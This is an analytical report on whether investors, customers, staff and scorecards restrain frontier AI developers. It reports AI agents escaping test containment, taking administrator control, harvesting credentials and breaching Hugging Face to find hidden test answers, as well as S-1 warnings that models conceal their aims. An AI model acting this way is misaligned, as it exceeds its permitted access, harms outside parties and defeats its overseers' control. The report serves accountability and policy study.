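Share prices respond least to the risk of human extinction, because investors can't protect themselves from it by selling. An investor who fears a scandal at Anthropic can sell the shares and hold cash, but the cash would be worthless too if humanity died out. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor who believes him could still sensibly buy the shares.

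### Investors who own a little of everything

A large pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so a catastrophe caused by one of them would also hurt the rest of its portfolio. Some finance scholars call such a fund a universal owner and argue that it should want each company to avoid harming the others.

Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of the developer in the example and 1 per cent of all other listed companies, which are together worth $100 trillion. If the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of their value, the extra tests avert an expected loss of $500 million on the fund's other shares and $75 million on its stake in the developer. Delay would cost the fund $300 million through that stake, so it should favour the delay. The net cost may be lower, because some of the sales the developer loses will go to rivals in which the fund also holds shares.

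But the result depends on the fund's other holdings. Seven companies with a large stake in AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, account for roughly a fifth of the MSCI World, a widely tracked share index (Caldecott 2026, *What do investors believe about AI?*). If the delay spread through the industry and lowered the value of a fifth of the fund's shares by 0.5 per cent, the fund would lose another $1 billion. It would then favour the delay only if it expected the wider slowdown to prevent much more harm. The fund also has no financial reason to count losses that no listed company bears, including most of the human harm from an epidemic.

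Diversified investors have sometimes acted together. In 2021 the small fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil with the support of large index funds. But the fund argued that Exxon's neglect of climate change hurt Exxon's own shareholders, so the vote is weak evidence that investors will sacrifice one company's profits to protect their other holdings. The win also depended on Exxon's shares carrying one vote each.

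Investors have so far asked companies mainly for procedures on AI. In October 2026, a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets called on companies to publish AI principles, have their boards oversee AI, show that they follow their policies and assess their effects. Caldecott, who is promoting a framework for investors on these questions, considers the statement important but notes that it takes no position on the issues that divide investors. He finds that few investors have worked out what they believe about AI.

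### Anthropic's warnings

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. If the statement misstates or omits something important, buyers can recover their losses from the company, even if it made an honest mistake. This gives a developer a strong reason to be frank with investors. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

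Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' capabilities might improve faster than its safety measures. Nolan reports that the company also warned it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have got better at concealing their aims. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and carries out some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment (Gadinis, 2026).

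These admissions are unusually candid, but most would apply to any frontier developer, so they give an investor little help in judging whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI. Anthropic's share price would reward caution only if it reflected that comparison.

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

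Securities law encourages this kind of disclosure because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to pay $350 million to settle claims that it had hidden a flaw exposing users' data on its Google+ social network. The settlement compensated shareholders for losses on Alphabet's stock, not users. Similarly, a developer has to tell investors about a failed containment test only if the failure matters to them, and an accident that hurts strangers may have little effect on a company worth over a trillion dollars.

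Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly objects that Anthropic describes harms as potential costs to itself. He proposes a separate statement of the harms to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, so it already has to report periodically on how it serves the people it affects. Chakravorti finds that its reports describe effort more than results.

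Disclosing risks can also expose a developer to legal claims. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A developer's warnings could help an injured person sue, but its silence could help a disappointed shareholder do the same. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages disclosure, and the threat of shareholder suits partly offsets that effect. But securities law gives a developer little reason to investigate dangers it does not yet know about. Anthropic also told investors that it cannot count on insurers to pay for the worst claims.

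### The price of caution

Anthropic has already lost business because of its safety positions. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute to risk "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere. A shareholder interested only in profit could see this as a reason to drop the restrictions.

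Delaying a model can also be expensive. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which implies an operating profit of about $1.8 billion. If a delay cut that revenue by a tenth and expenses stayed the same, the company would lose nearly all of that profit. Many of those expenses are hard to cut because some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

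In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises boards to work out, before approving a launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. A company does not really have the power to pause if pausing would cause a financial crisis. Sharma also wants boards to specify who can order a pause, who can override it and what happens to managers who ignore it.

Anthropic told investors that it decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold a model. This matches the February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the automatic pause. Under the current policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems make the danger unavoidable to justify proceeding, the board and a separate body,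 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report. This requirement is valuable because a company in a race is more likely to use that excuse than any other.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

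Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. The public can buy only Class A shares, and Anthropic warns that holders of these "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no vote. The founders keep their majority however many new shares Anthropic sells, and lose it only after the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days.

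The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, with no economic value and no expiry date. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic's success, one of which was empty in October. The four trustees at the time were Clinton Health Access Initiative head Neil Shah, national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

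The trust's main power is to choose directors. Anthropic says on the cover of the S-1 that the trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the board, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that this majority depends on one seat. The trust alone elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, so the founders can choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

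Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a release that Amodei supported. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they could not order him to stop. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. If the founders' three directors backed Amodei, the decision would rest with the seventh director, whom the trustees could not replace on their own. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

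Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement in court. According to Sharma, a group that wants to do so must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. At Anthropic's valuation, a stake that size would cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but it also stops investors from making it more careful, so the public has to rely on the founders. They told prospective shareholders that Anthropic had held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". That is some evidence that they will sacrifice profit for safety. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down the development of frontier models unless the rest of the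 industry does too.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation has been able to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation also received about 26 per cent of the shares, roughly the same as Microsoft, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has more money to spend on its charitable work when OpenAI's value rises. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would have to check decisions they had helped to make. California can try to enforce its agreement with OpenAI, a safeguard that Anthropic's structure lacks.

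OpenAI's history shows that a board can have legal control of a company and still be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full authority to do so, but investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered to hire him, and nearly all the staff threatened to follow. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. This suggests that a board would need the support of staff and investors to stop a dangerous project, though it was not a direct test, because the directors had not given safety as their reason.

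Google and Meta have no comparable public purpose in their charters. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent at Meta, because their shares carry ten votes each. The founders can therefore defeat any shareholder proposal they oppose. In 2024 shareholders of both companies voted down proposals for reports on the risks of AI-generated misinformation.

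| Company | Who has most say over the board | Do they profit if the company grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders, who share control of the deciding seat | The founders do, the trustees do not |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, for its charitable work |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Yes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Yes |

A founder with voting control could delay a model for a year, or refuse to delay it, against the wishes of every other shareholder.

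### Suing directors who ignore a danger

Shareholders without enough votes to control a company can still sue its directors. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors can be personally liable if they make no effort to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignore warnings about it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a judge allowed shareholders to sue the directors for failing to oversee the aircraft's safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing because shareholders in such a suit act on the company's behalf.

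Shareholder suits against directors for poor oversight are hard to win, and they would be harder without AI-specific regulation. Courts have mostly held directors responsible for ignoring breaches of the law, and have been reluctant to punish them for misjudging a business risk. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break any law. If no statute required a developer to contain the AI agents it tests, its directors could make the same defence, though computer-crime and consumer-protection law would still apply.

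A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to be cautious. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 decision that Gadinis describes, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of an ordinary corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people. Anthropic's directors could therefore defend an expensive delay more easily than Meta's, although courts usually give any board wide discretion if it can point to a long-term benefit for shareholders.

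The duty to balance interests is much weaker as a way to force a reluctant board to be careful. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so an outsider injured by Anthropic's model cannot. In a listed company, shareholders who together hold $2 million of stock can sue. But they will lose if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some sensible person might have approved.

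### Whether investors have ever paid for safety

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public could make some investors discount its shares. The company later sold them at $83, above its proposed range. They opened at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Some investors may have paid less than they would have without the warnings, but the warnings did not stop Anthropic from raising a record sum.

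Investment analysts consider governance, but mostly from the shareholder's point of view. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing and expected it to end up between 5.5 and 8.5. The score could change depending on, among other things, whether the founders would control the votes and whether the trust would keep its status. An investor might pay more if the answers were clear, even without caring whether the trust made anyone safer.

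There is no well-documented case of a commercial investor refusing to fund a frontier developer, charging it more or imposing conditions because its models might cause a catastrophe. Some investors may have declined privately, but a private refusal does little to change a company's behaviour when other investors are eager to buy the shares.

The closest examples of funders restraining a developer involve people with unusual motives. In 2017 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the funder, joined OpenAI's board to influence its approach to safety. The grant was a donation to a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy gave up no financial return. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the conditions came from the developer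 rather than the investor, as DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology.

Commercial investors have set conditions to protect their returns. In 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The restructuring was meant to remove a cap on investors' profits, and OpenAI's original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion round that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI finished in October, and the nonprofit kept control after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened.

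## Reputation: customers, staff and public ratings

Investors care about a developer's reputation mainly because it affects who buys its products and who will work for it. Reputational damage requires no court or regulator and can begin within hours of a news report. But it restrains a company only if people can see what the company did, can tell that it was to blame, care about what it did, and can buy from or work for another company.

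A weakness in any of these conditions weakens the whole effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $40 billion a year. If one of its agents escapes from a test, there is a 20 per cent chance that outsiders hear about it and, if they do, an 80 per cent chance that they trace it to the developer. A tenth of the company's revenue comes from customers who would mind, and half of those have an acceptable alternative. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $40 billion, or $320 million. If the same customers were equally upset by a chatbot's offensive answers, which everyone could see and trace, the expected loss would be $2 billion. The developer would have about six times as much reason to fix the chatbot as to prevent the escape, even if the escape were far more dangerous.

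Frontier AI meets the four conditions unevenly. Much of the riskiest work happens before release, inside the company, where customers and journalists cannot see it. Blame is clear when a developer admits fault, but after a cyberattack nobody may know which model the attacker used. Customers who dislike one developer's safety record may find its rivals little better. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a public scorecard of nine companies, the highest overall grade was a C+.

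Whether customers care depends heavily on who gets hurt. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared how much market value companies lost when they broke environmental laws with what they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs. A loss well above those costs would suggest that customers or suppliers were also punishing the company. The two amounts were similar, so the law, rather than customers or suppliers, imposed most of the penalty. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data.

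Companies that deceive investors fare much worse than companies that pollute. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found in 2008 that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. This is probably because investors and business partners fear being cheated next, whereas pollution seldom harms the polluter's own customers. An AI agent that attacks strangers is more like pollution than fraud. But these averages come mostly from ordinary violations, and a disaster that everyone traced to one developer could frighten its customers too.

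### Customers

The clearest customer backlash against a frontier developer came after OpenAI made a deal with the Department of War in late February 2026, while the department was in dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) put the value of OpenAI's contract at $200 million. On 28 February, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from the day before, according to the app tracker Sensor Tower (2026). The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9 per cent.

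The deal met all four conditions. It was public, OpenAI had clearly chosen it, many users had strong views about it, and they could download a rival app for free.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) examines how many users would have to leave before OpenAI's revenue suffered. A ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so about 833,000 subscribers would have to cancel for a year to offset a $200 million contract. The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed 2.5 million signatures. A third of the signers would have been enough if they were all paying subscribers, but many probably used the free version.

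A few days of uninstalls also give little indication of how many people came back. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that ChatGPT was already losing market share to Google's Gemini and other rivals three weeks before the deal, so the boycott cannot explain all of its later losses. The episode is good evidence that consumers can switch quickly, but weak evidence that they would do so over a failed containment test. There is no well-documented case of a similar exodus after such a failure.

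Business customers often put price first. The Republican chairs of two House committees warned in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The companies liked the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, while the chairs considered them a security risk. The Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek an F, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-. A business that runs one of these models on its own servers may reasonably think the danger to itself is small, but if it considers only that danger, its purchases give the developer no reason to protect anyone else.

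Safeguards can drive customers away. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the guardrails on commercial AI systems prompted analysts to switch to a Chinese model. According to Nolan, Anthropic's limits on military use impressed many consumers but lost it government business, and the company warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could also lead customers to demand extra contractual protections.

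### Staff

Employees come closest to meeting all four conditions. They can see unreleased models and internal test results, they often know who made a decision, and many could find well-paid work at a rival. A developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. But staff do not always use this power to push for caution. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed.

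In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team researching how to control AI more capable than people, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Such a resignation warns the public but also removes a critic from the company. OpenAI soon dissolved the team.

OpenAI was also requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. It dropped the requirement after the practice became public that month. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to enforce agreements that prevented criticism about risks. This is one of the better examples of reputation changing a developer's conduct.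 The practice harmed the same people OpenAI needed to recruit and keep.

The risks of speaking out also limit how far staff can restrain a developer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most of OpenAI's staff can be dismissed at any time and could lose valuable future payouts. Confidentiality terms can also silence former staff. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, wrote a critical memoir about the company, its owner, Meta, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 for each breach. Her case did not concern AI safety, but it could discourage an AI researcher at Meta from criticizing the company publicly.

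General law protects employees who report crimes or financial fraud, but its protection is less certain for those who report dangers that break no law. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Without AI-specific laws like this, an employee worried about a lawful but reckless experiment would depend largely on the employer's own policy.

A campaign to make those policies public has had some success. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, began asking developers to publish them in July 2025. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published a policy that December, and OpenAI, which had first published one in 2024, updated its own soon afterwards.

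AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is probably too generous, because California had already enacted SB 53, which would require large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel from January 2026. The campaign for publication may well have influenced Anthropic's decision, but it was not the only pressure on the company.

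Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the executive responsible for that policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. The Future of Life Institute gave nine companies' whistleblowing policies scores out of ten. Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored above 1.0. Anthropic received full marks for protecting reports about AI safety but zero for protecting people who go to the media after other channels have failed. No company received any points for publishing measures of how well its system worked. The institute's reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated some critics worse than their policies suggest.

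### The press and the public

Journalists can expose hidden practices, but they depend on leaks, victims and published documents. They have most influence over behaviour that anyone can observe. In 2025, unauthorised changes to the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, led it first to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements. In response, xAI published the instructions and promised to keep them up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI had last updated the public copy in December 2025, about six months before the institute finished collecting evidence.

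In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But people who distrust the whole industry have little reason to reward its most careful company, and many of them still use the industry's products. Public distrust may restrain developers more through politics, because a company that fears a strict new law has a reason to avoid scandals. That pressure would weaken if developers became confident that no such law would pass.

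### Scorecards

Scorecards are meant to improve visibility by comparing companies in a form that people without technical knowledge can use. For the *AI Safety Index*, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area scores, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). One area, existential safety, covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

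| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

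There is little evidence that these grades have changed what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States gave it another reason to publish one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) stresses the reviewers' finding that the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. xAI, whose grade fell to an F, failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

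The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It does not grade some important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in July 2026, the month the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. The reviewers had noticed that OpenAI completed some external testing only after its staff had been using a model widely. They could identify that weakness from documents, but could not tell from them whether agents were escaping from tests.

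Averaging can hide a dangerous weakness too. A company with an A in five areas and an F in the sixth would score 3.33, a B+, even if the failed area were the one most likely to cause a catastrophe. The choice of indicators is also open to dispute. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. Credit for the endorsement partly measures agreement with the institute's policy views.

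A newer rating tests models directly instead of relying on company documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index intended to help buyers choose a model. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to get around a model's refusals, and it rewards models that refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. It could help a bank choose a chatbot, but it would not show whether the developer can contain the agents it is testing.

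### When rivals share a reputation

If the public cannot tell developers apart, an accident at one harms them all. In a hypothetical example, six developers of equal size would split a $60 billion loss of sales equally after a serious accident at any one of them. A $200 million precaution would lower the chance of an accident at the least careful developer by one percentage point. That developer would save only an expected $100 million, so it would skip the precaution. Its five rivals would together save an expected $500 million, so they would gain by making it take the precaution.

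But each rival saves only $100 million. If policing the careless developer cost $150 million, no rival would do it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. They would also need a way to inspect and punish a competitor, which the nuclear industry's INPO had and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme originally lacked. Antitrust law may limit some methods, such as agreeing not to do business with the offender.

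When the public knows whom to blame, the careless company bears more of the loss, but its rivals have less reason to police it because they may win its customers. Anthropic gained customers this way from the boycott of ChatGPT.

After the Hugging Face breach, much of the industry defended itself against regulation. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban models with downloadable weights. OpenAI and Google signed the letter later, but Anthropic did not. Neither the alliance's stated purpose nor the letter's main request was to make OpenAI contain its agents, though the defensive tools may be useful and there are good arguments against such a ban. OpenAI could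 join the others in opposing a restriction that its own accident had made more likely.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been in contact for weeks about coordinating on safety, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Just Signalled Who Really Sets AI's Rules* (2026). Such talks could lead the companies to inspect one another, but they could equally produce a common position that protects the least careful participant.

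### Whether companies choose to disclose

Reputation restrains a developer most when safety helps it sell its products. Anthropic has built much of its public image on caution, and developers have disclosed embarrassing incidents that they could have tried to hide. A company that quickly admits a problem may keep the trust of customers, who would be angrier if they discovered a cover-up.

Customers can mostly judge the safety of the products they use, such as whether a product protects their data, but not how well its maker contains unreleased models. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than others although they differ little on the largest risks.

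A disclosure is also better evidence of good character if the company could realistically have stayed silent. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a developer $200 million in lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $1 billion. A developer that considers only its finances will stay silent unless it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. Customers cannot punish that silence, because they cannot tell a company that is hiding an incident from one that has nothing to report.

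The best-known disclosures came when exposure was already likely. Hugging Face reported the break-in a week before OpenAI said its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). In September OpenAI revealed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about other cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments and universities. To OpenAI's credit, the review behind this disclosure went well beyond the original incident. But any of the notified parties could have gone public, and state officials were already investigating. In *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026) accuses the company of delaying and objects that it still did not say how many incidents there had been.

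It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's disclosures were voluntary. Before its share prospectus became public in October 2026, the company had already acknowledged that its models reached outside systems, so the filing did not force the first admission. But the company was preparing to sell shares when it made that admission, and hiding an important incident from investors could have been very expensive. Journalists were also looking for cases like OpenAI's. A prompt report of a serious escape with no outside victim would be stronger evidence of voluntary candour, if the developer faced no investigation and was not about to sell shares.

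## The Hugging Face breach as a test of every mechanism

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, during a test that customers, insurers and officials could not observe. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

### From an internal test to an attack

OpenAI said in its technical report that it was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it used only internally. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were looking for hidden answers to the test, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

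OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the attack but says it did not intend their actions. The estimates of the attack's scale come from people who are suing the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, alleges that about 700 agents took part (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The California Attorney General alleges that "hundreds" of agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

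OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it was responsible for the breach. It had noticed unusual behaviour and started investigating, and then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. This account comes from OpenAI's August talk at Black Hat, a security conference, as summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

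Hugging Face disclosed limited damage. It said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, and it found no evidence of changes to its public models. When Scientific American reported this, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected partner or customer data.

### Signs that something was wrong

The agents had been causing trouble for weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives dates from LASST's complaint. These are consistent with the dates in OpenAI's talk and also cover what OpenAI did just before the attack.

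| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet | OpenAI and LASST |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of an internal OpenAI system | OpenAI and LASST |
| 4 July | Agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI starts to repair the system | OpenAI |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests | LASST |
| 10 and 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | LASST |

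According to these dates, the attack came 45 days after the agents first reached the internet. OpenAI had direct evidence of a problem six days before the attack. It fixed the fault that caused the outage, but if LASST is right, it restarted the tests before it understood how far its agents would go.

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the July escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. That makes it less reasonable to blame the company for failing to predict the agents' route, but after the outage it should still have expected them to look for a way out.

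The breach was also one of many incidents. California alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, though this count does not show how serious each one was. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the alleged targets, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

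Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of an even larger number: tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. These cases are unconfirmed and belong to a much looser category, so they should not be added to California's figure.

The evidence that staff warned OpenAI is weaker than the evidence from the outage. California's complaint quotes current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning is about the speed of AI development, and by itself it does not establish that anyone had reported a weakness in this test environment or that the warning came before July. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST goes further and alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control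 before they attacked Hugging Face, but no court has tested that claim.

### What the restraints did before and during the attack

The public record as of early December 2026 shows very little activity before the breach.

| Restraint | Before the breach | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges to governments | Covered dangerous abilities and theft of model weights, but not agents leaving a test | OpenAI signed the White House accord |
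| OpenAI's safety framework | Required most safeguards only after tests had revealed a danger | OpenAI monitored its tests and began work on new rules |
| General law | Threatened liability, but outsiders did not know about the escapes | Officials investigated, and they and others sued |
| Insurers, investors and customers | No documented pressure over containment | No documented change in cover or funding, or mass departure of customers |
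| Staff | General warnings, of uncertain date | Fifteen states asked OpenAI to protect employees who report harm |

OpenAI had said more about internal testing than its formal pledges required. California alleges that the company assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If both allegations are true, OpenAI had made the right promise, but the public had no way to discover that the company was breaking it.

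OpenAI also already had a suitable precaution in the guardrails it uses on products, which its technical report concludes would have classified the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, because a test cannot show what a model can do if the model refuses to try. But it could still have had a system alert staff when the agents went outside the test, since an alert would not have stopped them from attempting their tasks.

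Outside experts disagree about how careless OpenAI was. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal", though OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only later started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which Casper thinks should be standard. In a negligence case, OpenAI could use Saxe's first point as evidence of industry practice, and a claimant could use his second point and Casper's criticism to argue that the practice was inadequate.

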